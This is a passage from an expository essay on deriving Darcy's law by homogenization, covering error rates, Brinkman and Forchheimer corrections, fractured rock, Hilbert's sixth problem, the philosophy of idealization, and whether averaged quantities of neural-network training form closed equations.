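where ‖u‖ is the square root of the integral of u². For sin(2πx/ε) on an interval of length 1, the three sizes are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.

In the Stokes problem, the limit of the pressure doesn't depend on y, and the limit of the velocity is the flow that the cell problem describes. Averaging this flow over y gives Darcy's law. The 2022 paper *Darcy's Law for Porous Media with Multiple Microstructures* summarizes the classical result, in which the pressure converges strongly but the velocity only weakly. The velocity does converge strongly if we compare it with the full pattern u₀(x, x/ε) instead of its average.

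Darcy's law gives the exact volume of water that passes through the parallel tubes of the previous section, but the average flux q leaves out much about the flow. With a porosity of 0.4, the fluid in the middle of a tube moves five times as fast as q, so a dye would arrive much earlier than we would predict from q. The kinetic energy is 3.3 times the value we would calculate from q.

### How fast the error shrinks

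A convergence proof need not show how small ε has to be, so mathematicians have also looked for bounds on the error. Lozinski (2026), in *Quantitative homogenization of Stokes flow in a perforated domain under low regularity*, proves that the root-mean-square errors in the pressure and in the suitably scaled velocity are at most a constant times √ε. The velocity in this comparison includes the pattern inside the cells. The first such estimate, for two dimensions, had ε^(1/6) in place of √ε. For half-millimetre grains in a metre of sand, ε^(1/6) is 0.28 and √ε is 0.022. To bound the error, each number must be multiplied by a constant that the theorems don't evaluate.

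The error comes mostly from the outer wall. The homogenized flow can slide along the wall, but a viscous fluid has to stop there. The two velocities differ substantially in a layer about ε thick, and the error scales as the square root of that layer's volume, which gives √ε. *Darcy's Law for Porous Media with Multiple Microstructures* concludes that this rate can't be improved. In a periodic box without walls, Lozinski obtains an error proportional to ε.

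Lozinski's theorem also covers more realistic media, because it allows the solid to have corners and edges and to be attached to the wall. Earlier proofs required smooth grains, and most left a fluid-filled gap between the solid and the wall, so a connected structure would have floated freely.

### When the obstacles are much smaller than the gaps

In Tartar's proof, the grains shrink in proportion to the distance between them. Real grains have a fixed size, and the limit only serves to identify which terms are negligible. When a problem contains two or more small quantities, the macroscopic law can depend on how fast they shrink relative to one another, which is called the limiting regime.

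Allaire worked this out for obstacles of any size. The critical size can be found from the drag on a single sphere, an argument that Höfer and Hübner-Rosenau (2026), in *Homogenization of the Navier-Stokes equations in a randomly perforated domain*, give in a more general form. By Stokes' law, slow fluid passing a sphere of radius a at speed V exerts a drag of 6πμaV. If the spheres are a distance s apart, each unit of volume contains 1/s³ of them, so their total resistance per unit volume is 6πμaV/s³. The ordinary viscous friction in a system of width L is about μV/L². The ratio of resistance to friction is

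6πaL²/s³

In units where L is 1, the distance s is ε, and the two forces are comparable when a is about ε³. Lu states the three cases in terms of σ² = ε³/a, in units where the viscosity is 1:

σ → 0 (larger obstacles): u/σ² → A(f − ∇p)

σ → σ* (critical size): −∇²u + ∇p + A⁻¹u/σ*² = f

σ → ∞ (smaller obstacles): −∇²u + ∇p = f

In every case ∇·u = 0 as well. The vector f is an outside force such as gravity, and A is a matrix that depends only on the shape of one obstacle. For spheres, A⁻¹ is 6π. Obstacles larger than the critical size lead to Darcy's law, and smaller ones leave the Stokes equations unchanged. At the critical size, the limit is Brinkman's law, which contains both kinds of friction. Brinkman proposed it in the 1940s, and Allaire (1991) derived it for obstacles of size ε³ spaced ε apart in *Homogenization of the Navier-Stokes equations in open sets perforated with tiny holes*.

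In a cubic metre of fluid with fixed specks one centimetre apart, the critical radius of the specks is one micrometre. At that size, the million specks fill only about four trillionths of the space, yet their drag is some 19 times the ordinary viscous friction. If their radius were 0.1 mm, the drag would be a hundred times larger, and Darcy's law would be a good approximation. If it were one nanometre, the drag would be only 2 per cent of the friction.

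For sparse spheres, the drag argument also gives the permeability, K = s³/(6πa). This formula assumes that the spheres don't disturb one another. When the radius is a quarter of the cell's width, it gives K = 0.21s², about three times the 0.07s² that Bang and Lukkassen computed from the cell problem. Höfer (2022), in *Homogenization of the Navier-Stokes equations in perforated domains in the inviscid limit*, explains the difference. When obstacles are about as large as the gaps between them, their drags no longer add up, and we have to solve the periodic cell problem.

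We can use Brinkman's law to check whether its extra term matters in a given medium. Under this law, the velocity near a wall rises from zero to Darcy's value over a distance of about √K. In Darcy's sand, that distance is about 5 micrometres, a hundredth of the diameter of a half-millimetre grain. The extra term is of no use for sand because an average over many grains has no meaning at such a small distance.

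Experiments are consistent with this restriction. *Homogenization of the Stokes equations in a domain perforated* (Hadré and Höfer, 2026) cites vast experimental evidence for Darcy's law but finds that few data match Brinkman's. Some researchers have adjusted the viscosity in Brinkman's equation to fit their measurements. Others reply that the equation holds only when the solid fills very little of the space, in which case the viscosity should stay the same.

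The shape of the obstacles can change the critical size enormously. Hadré and Höfer prove that the same three laws hold for a lattice of thin rods, but the regime depends on

1/(s²|ln a|)

where s is the spacing of the rods and a their radius, both divided by the width of the system. The critical case is the one where this expression approaches a positive constant. If we set it equal to 1 for rods 20 cm apart in a system one metre wide, the radius is about 10⁻¹¹ m, less than that of an atom. For spheres at the same spacing, the critical radius is 8 mm. Thickening the rods to a radius of 1 mm would increase their drag only about 3.6 times by this formula, because the drag depends on the logarithm of the radius. Their proof doesn't yet cover rods whose radius shrinks like a power of the spacing, such as s².

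### When the flow is fast

Darcy's law also assumes that inertia is negligible inside the pores. In a mathematical limit, the size of the inertia depends on how the viscosity shrinks. Höfer gives the obstacles size ε^α and the fluid viscosity ε^γ, and finds that the drag is of order ε^(α+γ−3). The critical case is therefore α + γ = 3, and a small obstacle in a more viscous fluid can exert the same drag as a larger one in a thinner fluid. For α between 1 and 3, Höfer derives Darcy's law when α + γ is below 3 and γ is below 3/2. Höfer and Hübner-Rosenau extended the critical case and the case of weaker drag to randomly placed obstacles that are small enough that they are very unlikely to overlap.

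The bound of 3/2 on γ comes from the Reynolds number inside the pores, which is of order ε^(3−2γ). When γ is below 3/2, the Reynolds number goes to zero with ε, and inertia disappears from the limit. When γ = 3/2 and the grains are as large as the gaps, the Reynolds number stays of order 1. Mikelić and Marušić-Paloka showed that the limit in this case is a nonlinear law in which the flow at one point also depends on conditions elsewhere.

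For slow flows, we can calculate the first correction by expanding the solution in powers of the Reynolds number, a method that *On the Inertia Effects on the Darcy Law* describes as common in homogenization. Consider a medium that looks the same from both ends. Reversing the pressure gradient must reverse the flow, so the series for the gradient can't contain a term in q², which would keep its sign. The first correction is cubic:

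−∇p = (μ/K)(1 + b Re_K²) q

where Re_K = ρ√K|q|/μ

Re_K is a Reynolds number that uses √K as its length, and b depends on the shape of the pores. For faster flows, engineers use a law with a quadratic correction, which Forchheimer proposed on empirical grounds:

−∇p = (μ/K)(1 + c_F Re_K) q

The coefficient c_F is a number without units that engineers measure. Giovannini, Fumagalli and Patacchini (2024), in *Predicting nonlinear-flow regions in highly heterogeneous porous media using adaptive constitutive laws*, use this formula to calculate the error of Darcy's law. If F stands for c_F Re_K, Darcy's law underestimates the pressure gradient by the fraction

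F/(1 + F)

Darcy's fastest trial, at 29.4 litres a minute, had a flux of about 5 mm/s. For a permeability of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ m², within the range found for the fourth packing, Re_K is 0.028. (Using a half-millimetre grain as the length instead of √K would give a Reynolds number of 2.5, so a published limit is of little use unless it specifies the length.) Beds of packed grains typically have a c_F of about 0.55, which makes the error in Darcy's law 1.5 per cent. That is too small to notice in measurements made while the supply pressure was fluctuating.

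The error would reach 10 per cent at a flux of 3.7 cm/s, which requires almost 140 metres of head per metre of sand. Darcy was right to suspect a limit, but his largest head loss was 13.93 metres, so he could not have reached it with that apparatus.

The limit is much lower in gravel. By the Kozeny–Carman equation, a bed of 5 mm grains with a porosity of 0.4 has a permeability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ m². With the same c_F, Darcy's law is off by 10 per cent at a flux of 1.3 mm/s, and a head loss of 6 millimetres per metre is enough to produce that flux. Darcy's measurements alone would give no reason to expect the law to fail in gravel at such a small gradient. The failure can be predicted by comparing inertia with friction, although the exact figure relies on a measured coefficient.

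The derivation is less successful at supplying the replacement law. Höfer writes that a rigorous derivation of Forchheimer's law "seems currently out of reach". Lasseux and Valdés-Parada (2017), in *On the developments of Darcy's law to include inertial and slip effects*, note that even clear formal derivations of the inertial corrections appeared only recently, long after engineers had begun using the corrections. Lasseux, Abbasian Arani and Ahmadi (2011), in *On the stationary macroscopic inertial effects for one phase flow*, call the correction's dependence on velocity "controversial", and study how the change from weak to strong inertia varies with porosity, disorder and the direction of flow. According to Agnaou, Lasseux and Ahmadi (2017), inertia sets in gradually while the flow is still steady and laminar, and it can matter in filters and near oil wells.

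A nonlinearity in the microscopic equations can disappear in the limit. In *Qualitative/quantitative homogenization of some non-Newtonian flows in perforated domains*, Lu and Oschmann (2024) studied fluids whose viscosity changes with the shear rate, as in many polymer solutions. For obstacles somewhat smaller than the gaps, they still obtained the linear Darcy's law, because the shear becomes so weak that only the viscosity at zero shear appears in the result.

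### When part of the medium responds slowly

Friction takes a time of roughly ρℓ²/μ to act across a pore, where ℓ is now the width of the pore. For water in a pore 0.1 mm wide, this is about a hundredth of a second. The derivation so far has assumed that the fluid adjusts instantly to the macroscopic pressure gradient, but if the pressure changes this quickly, the flow also depends on past pressure gradients. Höfer notes that Allaire derived such a Darcy's law with memory in 1992, for a viscosity that shrinks like ε².

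Fractured rock can have a much longer memory. It consists of porous blocks, called the matrix, separated by a network of cracks. Fluid moves easily through the cracks, but most of it may be stored in the blocks. The medium has three length scales: the pores, the blocks and the whole reservoir. *Derivation of the double porosity model of single phase flow* (Arbogast, Douglas and Hornung, 1990) starts from Darcy's law in both the blocks and the cracks, which already averages over the pores, and then homogenizes again.

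An ordinary second homogenization would give one average permeability for the whole reservoir. They call this "quite inadequate", because the exchange of fluid between blocks and cracks strongly affects the flow. The time a pressure change takes to spread through a block is about

t = φμcℓ²/k

where φ is the porosity of the block, c the compressibility of the fluid, ℓ the width of the block and k its permeability. If k stayed fixed while the blocks shrank, this time would go to zero, and every block would adjust at once. Arbogast and colleagues therefore make the permeability of the blocks shrink like ε², which keeps t the same.

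Without gravity or outside sources, and written for the pressure, their limit is

Φc ∂p/∂t − ∇·((K/μ)∇p) = S

φc ∂P/∂t − ∇_y·((k/μ)∇_y P) = 0, with P = p on the surface of the block

S = −c⟨φ ∂P/∂t⟩

Here p is the pressure in the cracks, and Φ and K are the porosity and permeability of the crack network. P(x, y, t) is the pressure at position y inside the block located at x. The source S is the fluid that the blocks release into the cracks, averaged over the whole cell. When p falls, fluid near the surface of each block leaves first, and fluid from the interior follows.

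The current crack pressure therefore doesn't determine how it will change next, because the change also depends on the fluid left in the blocks. A description that keeps only p is not closed. We can close it by including P, as Arbogast and colleagues do, or by solving for P, which gives an equation for p with memory.

Whether this complication is necessary depends on the time t. For blocks 10 metres across with a porosity of 0.1 and a permeability of 10⁻¹⁷ m², and a liquid as viscous as water with a compressibility of 10⁻⁹ per pascal, t is about a million seconds, or 12 days. If the pressure in the cracks changes over years, the pressure in the blocks stays close to it, and a single pressure is enough. If someone opens a well and watches the pressure for an hour, the pressure inside the blocks has hardly begun to change, and a single-pressure model would treat their fluid as already available.

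## What a derivation explains that a measurement does not

Darcy's measurements show that the flow through sand is proportional to the loss of head. The derivation should show why. Written out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The water in the pores obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and sticks to the grains.
2. The flow is slow, the grains are about as large as the gaps between them, and their arrangement has the same statistics throughout the column.
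3. Under these conditions, the average flow approaches Darcy's law as ε goes to zero, with the permeability that the cell problem gives.
4. In real sand, ε is small enough for the limit to be a good approximation.
5. Therefore the sand obeys Darcy's law because of these facts, whatever its other details.

We can check the conditions in line 2 without measuring permeability, by examining the grains and estimating the Reynolds number. Line 3 is a theorem for periodic media, and for random media under further assumptions. The proportionality between flow and pressure difference comes from the linearity of the Stokes equations, not from the limit, so it holds in any column, even one with a single crooked pore.

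The limit also explains why the flow is proportional to A/L, with the same coefficient for every column of the same sand. Blocks of sand only a few grains wide would each have a different coefficient. Homogenization therefore explains why permeability is a property of the sand and not just of one column.

### Fluid equations from colliding particles

The Navier–Stokes equations in line 1 treat water as a continuous substance, so they are themselves macroscopic compared with its molecules. Their viscosity is an effective coefficient, which engineers usually measure.

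In 1900 David Hilbert made deriving such equations from the motion of atoms part of his sixth problem. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) derived them in *Hilbert's sixth problem* for a gas of N hard spheres of diameter d in a periodic box of width 1. The spheres move in straight lines and bounce off one another without losing energy.

The proof takes two limits. In three dimensions, N first goes to infinity and d to zero while α = Nd², which measures how often a sphere collides, stays fixed. The result is the Boltzmann equation:

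∂n/∂t + v·∇n = α Q(n, n)

Here n(t, x, v) is the density of spheres at position x with velocity v at time t. The left side describes free motion, and Q counts the collisions that leave a sphere with velocity v minus those that change a sphere's velocity from v to another. Then α goes to infinity, and collisions become so frequent that the velocities at each point settle into a bell-shaped distribution whose averages obey the fluid equations. Near equilibrium, these are the Navier–Stokes equations and an equation for heat. The viscosity follows from the collision rule, much as permeability follows from the cell problem.

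The hardest step was closure, because the exact equation for the density of one sphere contains the joint density of two, the equation for two contains the joint density of three, and so on. The Boltzmann equation ends this chain by treating spheres that are about to collide as statistically independent. But collisions create dependence, and the same spheres may collide again. Oscar Lanford justified this assumption for short times in 1975. Kenig (2026), who wrote *On particles and waves* to mark Deng's Fields Medal, explains that later results were still limited to short times, small solutions or linearized problems. Deng and colleagues showed that repeated collisions have a negligible effect for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a well-behaved solution.

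The spheres fill a fraction of the box proportional to Nd³ = αd, which goes to zero in the first limit. Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, correctly objects that the derivation therefore covers only dilute gases. This excludes the water in Darcy's sand, whose molecules are closely packed. Gao also argues that raising α at a fixed d would overfill the box, but the theorem avoids this by shrinking d first for each α. The resulting equations describe a gas, but this is not a fault in the proof, since real gases obey them too. A direct route from particles to fluid equations, without the Boltzmann equation, might cover liquids, but according to Kenig, progress on it has so far needed extra assumptions such as artificial random forces.

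The theorem also allows α to grow while d shrinks, but only very slowly. Over one unit of the fluid equations' time, the condition is

α² ≪ √(log|log d|)

For air in a box one metre wide, d is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and α is about 4 million. The right side is only about 1.8, so the theorem gives no estimate of the error for ordinary air.

Nobody has rigorously derived the Navier–Stokes equations for water, which are the starting point for deriving Darcy's law. The derivation still explains Darcy's law, because experiments without sand support those equations and provide the viscosity. An explanation can start from a measured law if the evidence for that law doesn't depend on the law being explained. For neural networks, the starting equations need no such evidence, because they define the network and its training.

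### Limits that no real medium reaches

No sand has ε = 0, so line 3 on its own describes a sequence of imaginary media. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2011) distinguishes two uses of such a limit. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealization is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the first inexactly.

Norton uses simple shapes to show that the limit of a property needn't be a property of the limiting system. As a capsule of radius 1 (a cylinder with rounded ends) gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder of that radius. An ellipsoid stretched in one direction approaches the same infinite cylinder, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. As a sphere grows, its ratio approaches zero, but there is no infinite sphere to have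 that ratio.

In *Steel and bone*, Batterman and Green describe homogenization as the search for a fictitious uniform material that behaves like the real one. In Norton's terms, this material is an idealization. For porous media, it gives the right values for some quantities and the wrong values for others. A uniform material with velocity q everywhere has the same flux as the parallel tubes of the earlier example but less than a third of their kinetic energy, however narrow the tubes become. Similarly, the cylinder gives the wrong ratio for long ellipsoids. We can avoid the mismatch by using the limit only as an approximation for the flux and the pressure.

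Some physicists think infinite systems are indispensable. Norton quotes David Ruelle, who thinks so because only infinite systems have perfectly sharp phase transitions, such as an exact boiling point. Norton replies that the successful calculations use limits of the properties of finite systems. Jeremy Butterfield argues in *Less is Different* (2011) that behaviour deduced in an infinite limit already appears in a weaker form before the limit, and that this weaker form is the physically real one.

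Darcy's law fits this view well. Explaining it requires the error to be small at ε = 0.0005, but doesn't require an infinite medium. The theorems only partly establish that the error is small, because their bounds contain an unknown constant. The rest of the evidence comes from permeabilities computed from scans of rocks, with the pores at their actual size.

### Showing which details are irrelevant

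For the philosopher Robert Batterman, the main part of the explanation is the phrase "whatever its other details" in the argument's conclusion. In *The Tyranny of Scales*, Batterman (2011) points out that materials with very different atoms fall into large classes, such as the elastic solids that two coefficients describe. The question is whether knowledge of smaller scales can account for these classes and determine the coefficients. In a review of Batterman's book *A Middle Way* (2021), Bursten explains that Batterman wants philosophers to ask how systems with different microscopic structures can behave alike, rather than whether one theory reduces to another.

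Batterman and Rice (2014) apply this idea to models in *Minimal Model Explanations*. In one example, a model fluid's particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. No real fluid looks like that, but the average flow of the particles resembles real fluid flow. On their account, the model explains because we can show that the details distinguishing it from real fluids make no difference on a large scale. Marc Lange raised three objections. *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2022) answers that his objections concern the relation between a model and one particular system, while Batterman and Rice set out to explain a pattern across many systems.

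The derivation of Darcy's law shows which microscopic details don't matter. The cell problem is linear for every pore shape, so the law has the same linear form whatever the shape. The chemistry of the grains doesn't matter as long as the fluid sticks to them, and the fluid's molecules matter only through its density and viscosity. Pore shape does affect permeability, though, and is most of the reason one sandstone can be four times as permeable as another.

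Batterman and Green emphasize structures of intermediate size, such as the cracks and crystal boundaries that the stiffness of steel depends on. A model of a small piece of atomic lattice doesn't contain these structures, and Batterman and Green conclude that modelling from the bottom up is "almost always doomed to fail". Darcy's law isn't a clear counterexample. Its derivation starts from the equations for flow inside the pores, but it also takes as given the arrangement of the grains, which those equations don't determine.

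In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton complains that debates about reduction confuse two meanings of "level", one contrasting molecular with thermodynamic descriptions and the other contrasting a few components with many. A crack can form only in an enormous number of atoms, so the failure of a small atomic model is no evidence that the stiffness of steel depends on anything beyond the arrangement of its atoms. In practice nobody can compute with that many atoms, and Batterman and Green are right that engineers have to know which intermediate structures to keep.

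### Two media with the same permeability

Suppose two blocks contain straight parallel tubes. In block A the tubes have a radius of 0.1 mm and take up 40 per cent of the cross-section. In block B the tubes are twice as wide but take up only 10 per cent. The formula K = nR²/8 gives both blocks a permeability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m² along the tubes.

If we seal the blocks in pipes and repeat Darcy's experiment, the flow through each block is the same at any given pressure difference, as long as it is slow and steady. More precise measurements wouldn't distinguish the blocks, because Darcy's law depends on the medium only through its permeability, K. We can calculate K from the pore structure, but we can't determine the structure from K, because many other structures, including flat parallel cracks, could have the same permeability.

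Other measurements do distinguish the blocks. The average speed of the fluid inside the tubes is q/n, which is 2.5q in block A and 10q in block B, so dye passes through block B in a quarter of the time. Darcy's law also fails at a different flux in each block. Flow in a straight tube usually becomes turbulent at a Reynolds number of about 2,000, based on the tube's diameter, which for water corresponds to a flux of about 4 m/s in block A and 0.5 m/s in block B.

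Bone is a real case where one macroscopic number is not enough. Batterman and Green report that much of the increase in fracture risk with age is independent of bone density. The interior of many bones is a network of thin struts, and two bones of equal density can differ in how well the struts are connected. Density, like permeability, leaves out part of the structure, and in bone the connections it leaves out help determine when the bone breaks.

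### Deriving a law that is already known

Mathematicians derived Darcy's law long after engineers had accepted it. They could choose how fast the obstacles shrink, and that choice determines the resulting law. Similarly, Arbogast and colleagues chose a scaling for their rock blocks that kept the delayed exchange of fluid in the limit. With enough such choices, a mathematician could work backwards from almost any known law to a derivation of it.

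The best protection is for the derivation to predict something its authors didn't use to construct it, most obviously the coefficient. Neumann and colleagues passed this test for sandstones, because the errors in their computed permeabilities were small compared with the differences between the rocks. Those differences can't be inferred from the linear form of the law.

The derivation should also predict where the law fails. Comparing inertia with friction only partly does this for gravel, because the exact threshold relied on a measured coefficient. Experimenters can also test the choice of limiting regime. For widely spaced spheres, size and spacing determine whether Darcy's law, Brinkman's law or the Stokes equations should hold, and both can be measured before the flow starts.

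### Four other ways of relating parts and wholes

Curve fitting adjusts the constants in a formula to match the data. Within the range of the measurements, a fitted curve can predict more accurately than a derived law, but it doesn't explain why the formula has that form, and it offers little indication of when predictions outside that range will fail. The Kozeny–Carman equation failed outside its measured range, for widely spaced spheres.

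Renormalization is closer to homogenization, but it removes microscopic detail in repeated rounds instead of in a single limit. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Renormalization Theory for Heterogeneous Materials* explains that new terms can appear in the model at each round. If the procedure is stable, the form of the model soon stops changing, though its coefficients keep changing.

We can try this on the layered wall. Merge neighbouring layers of equal thickness in pairs, and give each pair the conductivity

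k′ = 2/(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

Renormalization merges adjacent layers in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. If the layers' conductivities alternate between 1 and 100, one round gives 1.98 everywhere, and further rounds change nothing. If the conductivities are random, the blocks become more alike with each round. Homogenization can skip the intermediate rounds because the layers are much thinner than the wall. Renormalization is more useful when a medium has structure at every scale in between, as it does just above the threshold for flow.

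Causal abstraction compares a detailed system with a simpler causal model. A researcher assigns groups of microscopic variables to the variables of the simpler model, then checks whether interventions have matching effects in both. Atticus Geiger and colleagues did this for neural networks in 2021. They replaced some of a network's internal values with those it had computed for another input, and checked whether the output changed as the simpler model predicted. The method doesn't require many parts or taking a limit, but the researcher has to propose the simpler model first. A successful homogenization should pass the same kind of check. If we raise the inlet pressure, solving for the flow in every pore and then averaging should give the flux that Darcy's law predicts.

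Circuit tracing follows individual parts instead of averaging over them. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", mainly to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Doing the same for sand would mean following the water through particular pores, which would be of little use in ordinary sand, where the flow spreads over an enormous number of them. It would be more informative than an average just above the threshold at which water can flow through at all, where a few paths carry nearly all of it. A network's overall loss could depend on a great many parts, like flow in ordinary sand, while the way it completes one kind of sentence depends on only a few, like flow near the threshold.

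### Tests for an explanation of a network law

Researchers disagree about how far existing theories of deep learning apply to the networks that engineers actually train. The derivation of Darcy's law suggests seven tests for any theory that claims to explain a macroscopic law of networks:

1. The theory starts from the real architecture and training rule, and researchers have checked its simplifying assumptions in trained networks. If it treats the weights as independent, for example, the relevant averages must behave as they would for independent weights.
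2. Its macrostate is closed. Two networks with the same averages but different individual weights should still have the same averages later on.
3. It gives the coefficients of the law in terms of the architecture, the data and the training settings, without fitting them to the curve it is meant to explain.
4. It predicts where the law stops holding, and experiments beyond that point confirm the change.
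5. Its error is already small for networks of practical size, and it shrinks at the predicted rate as they grow.
6. Changing a detail that the theory treats as irrelevant leaves the law as it was, and changing a relevant one shifts the coefficients by the predicted amount.
7. It correctly predicts some other quantity for which rival mechanisms give a different value, as the travel time of a dye does for the two blocks of tubes.

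## Whether averages of a network can predict themselves

An engineer can predict the pressure inside a column of sand from the permeability and the pressures at the two ends, without information about individual pores. A macroscopic law of neural-network training would also have to be closed, meaning that the network's present averages determine its later averages.

When the learning rate is very small, gradient descent approximates a smooth motion through parameter space, called gradient flow:

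dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Suppose we keep only a few quantities z = Π(θ), where Π is the rule for computing them from the parameters θ. By the chain rule, they change at the rate

dz/dt = −Π′(θ) ∇L(θ)

where Π′ is the matrix of derivatives of z. The macrostate z is closed if the right side equals some function G(z). In other words, any two parameter settings with the same z must also have the same dz/dt, and a single pair that violates this is enough to rule closure out.

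Mathematicians call this property exact lumpability. Horstmeyer and Atay (2016), in *Characterization of Exact Lumpability for Vector Fields on Smooth Manifolds*, trace its study to work in the 1960s on Markov chains, which are random processes that jump between states, and on chemical reactions. Closure is easy to achieve, because the full list of parameters is closed, and so is any quantity that never changes. Closure is useful only when the macrostate is small and includes something we want to predict.

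### How the outputs change during training

The outputs on the training data are an obvious macrostate to try. Let u be the list of these outputs and ℓ(u) the loss, which depends on the parameters only through u. Let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂uⱼ/∂θₚ, with one row for each output and one column for each parameter. A change in the parameters changes the outputs by du/dt = J dθ/dt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ∇ℓ. Together these give

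du/dt = −K∇ℓ(u), with K = JJᵀ

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Its entry Kⱼₖ is the product of the derivatives of outputs j and k with respect to a parameter, summed over all parameters. It therefore measures how much a training step on input k changes the output on input j.

This equation has the same form as Darcy's law. In both, a symmetric matrix turns a gradient into a rate of change, and the system never moves up the gradient. For the network, this means dℓ/dt = −∇ℓᵀK∇ℓ is never positive, so the loss can't rise. But sand keeps its permeability while water flows through it, and K depends on the weights, which change during training.

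### The same output at two different speeds

*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a network that has two weights, a and w, and output u = aw. The target is 2 and the loss is ½(u − 2)². The derivatives of the output with respect to a and w are w and a, so K = a² + w².

Network A starts with weights (1, 1) and network B with (2, ½). Both have an output of 1, but K is 2 for A and 4.25 for B. Since du/dt = −K(u − 2), A's output initially rises at a rate of 2 and B's at 4.25. Solving the equations shows that A takes 0.275 units of time to get halfway from 1 to the target and B takes 0.153, so the current output alone is not enough to predict later outputs.

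We can repair this by adding K to the macrostate:

du/dt = −K(u − 2)

dK/dt = −4u(u − 2)

These equations are closed, but they have two variables, as many as the network has weights. The model of fractured rock needed a similar extra variable, the pressure inside the blocks.

There is also a way to keep one variable. During training the difference λ = a² − w² stays constant, and Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, use this to eliminate the weights:

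du/dt = −√(λ² + 4u²) ∇ℓ(u)

λ is 0 for network A and 3.75 for network B. Each network now has a closed equation for its output, and the starting weights matter only through λ. Like permeability, λ depends on the microscopic state but stays fixed while the macroscopic variable changes.

Larger networks have conserved quantities too. In a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, whose function σ replaces negative values with zero, each hidden neuron has one: the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. Marcotte and colleagues show that products of weights along paths through a ReLU network obey a closed equation for a dense set of starting weights, meaning that any choice of weights has a suitable one arbitrarily close to it. But the conserved quantities remove only about one variable per hidden neuron, so the description is still almost as large as the network.

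### When the outputs are enough

The first theorem of Wang and colleagues gives the condition under which the outputs need no extra variables. K is a function of u alone exactly when any two parameter settings with the same outputs also have the same K. If the settings that produce given outputs form a connected set, it is enough to check that K stays the same, to first order, under every small change in the parameters that leaves the outputs the same.

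The two-weight network fails this test because K varies along the curve aw = 1. A model whose output is a linear function of its parameters passes, since its K never changes. For a single loss the condition is weaker, because only the product K∇ℓ has to be the same, not every entry of K.

This theorem compares all settings with the same outputs, including ones that training from a given start would never reach. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, asks a less demanding question by fixing the starting weights and following only the paths that lead from there. The networks are linear, with two weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no function σ, so their outputs depend only on the product Z = W₂W₁. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, then

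dZ/dt = −(W₂W₂ᵀG + GW₁ᵀW₁)

Tao assumes that the hidden layer is wider than the input and the output, and requires one rule for the coefficients of G to hold for every loss. Random starting weights meet this requirement with probability one when there is one input and one output, but with probability zero when there are more of either, because closure then requires a special balance between the two matrices. The easy repair of the two-weight network is therefore an exception even among linear networks.

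Keeping more variables does work here. The matrices W₂W₂ᵀ and W₁ᵀW₁ change at rates that depend only on Z and G, for example

d(W₂W₂ᵀ)/dt = −(GZᵀ + ZGᵀ)

so together with Z they form a closed macrostate, which Tao credits to Zhang and Peyré. Its size doesn't depend on the number of hidden neurons. A network with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 1,000 hidden neurons has 20,000 weights, but this macrostate has only 210 variables. Tao's negative result also leaves open approximate closure and closure for one particular loss.

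### Adding averages until the equations close

The exact-closure theorem of Wang and colleagues applies to any macrostate, not only to the outputs. It is the lumpability condition applied to training. In practice, we differentiate each average we have kept and check whether the derivative depends on anything other than those averages. If it does, we add the new quantity to the set and differentiate that too.

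This procedure may never end. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) writes out what happens for a general network with squared loss:

dOₛ/dt = Oₛ₊₁ (y − u)

Here y is the list of targets, O₁ is the output, O₂ is the neural tangent kernel, and each later O is a more complicated kernel. Every equation contains the next kernel, much as the density of one colliding sphere depended on the joint density of two. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) proves that under certain conditions on the width and the data, we can stop after finitely many equations and still approximate the neural tangent kernel as closely as we like. In networks whose kernel stays fixed as the width grows, the chain of equations ends at K.

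Wang and colleagues found a nonlinear network for which the procedure ends without an approximation. It has one input x, one output and m hidden ReLU neurons:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢ max(wᵢx + bᵢ, 0)

Each neuron has three parameters, a, w and b, and is active at x when wx + b is positive. Sort the neurons into groups, so that all the neurons in a group are active on the same training points. Let eⱼ be the error at training point xⱼ. For each group, define p = −Σeⱼxⱼ and q = −Σeⱼ, where the sums run over the points on which the group is active. If we scale time so that the factor 1/m disappears, every neuron in the group obeys

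da/dt = pw + qb, dw/dt = pa, db/dt = qa

The neurons share p and q, and their equations are linear in their own parameters. The rate of change of a product such as aw is therefore a combination of other products of two parameters. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for a sum over the group divided by m, we get

d⟨aw⟩/dt = p⟨a² + w²⟩ + q⟨wb⟩

d⟨ab⟩/dt = p⟨wb⟩ + q⟨a² + b²⟩

d⟨a² + w²⟩/dt = 4p⟨aw⟩ + 2q⟨ab⟩

d⟨a² + b²⟩/dt = 2p⟨aw⟩ + 4q⟨ab⟩

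d⟨wb⟩/dt = p⟨ab⟩ + q⟨aw⟩

The right-hand sides of these equations introduce no new quantities. A sixth average is unnecessary because a² − w² − b² is constant for each neuron. The errors in p and q depend on the network's outputs, which the averages also determine. At a training point x, the output is the sum of ⟨aw⟩x + ⟨ab⟩ over the groups that are active there. The five averages for all the groups therefore form a closed macrostate, which also determines K.

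### A test with 240 neurons

Wang and colleagues checked these equations on a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters. They trained it on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with targets 0.65, −0.35 and 0.55. The neurons fell into three groups, which gave 15 averages. They solved the 720 equations for the parameters and, separately, the 15 equations for the averages, from matching initial values up to time 0.17.

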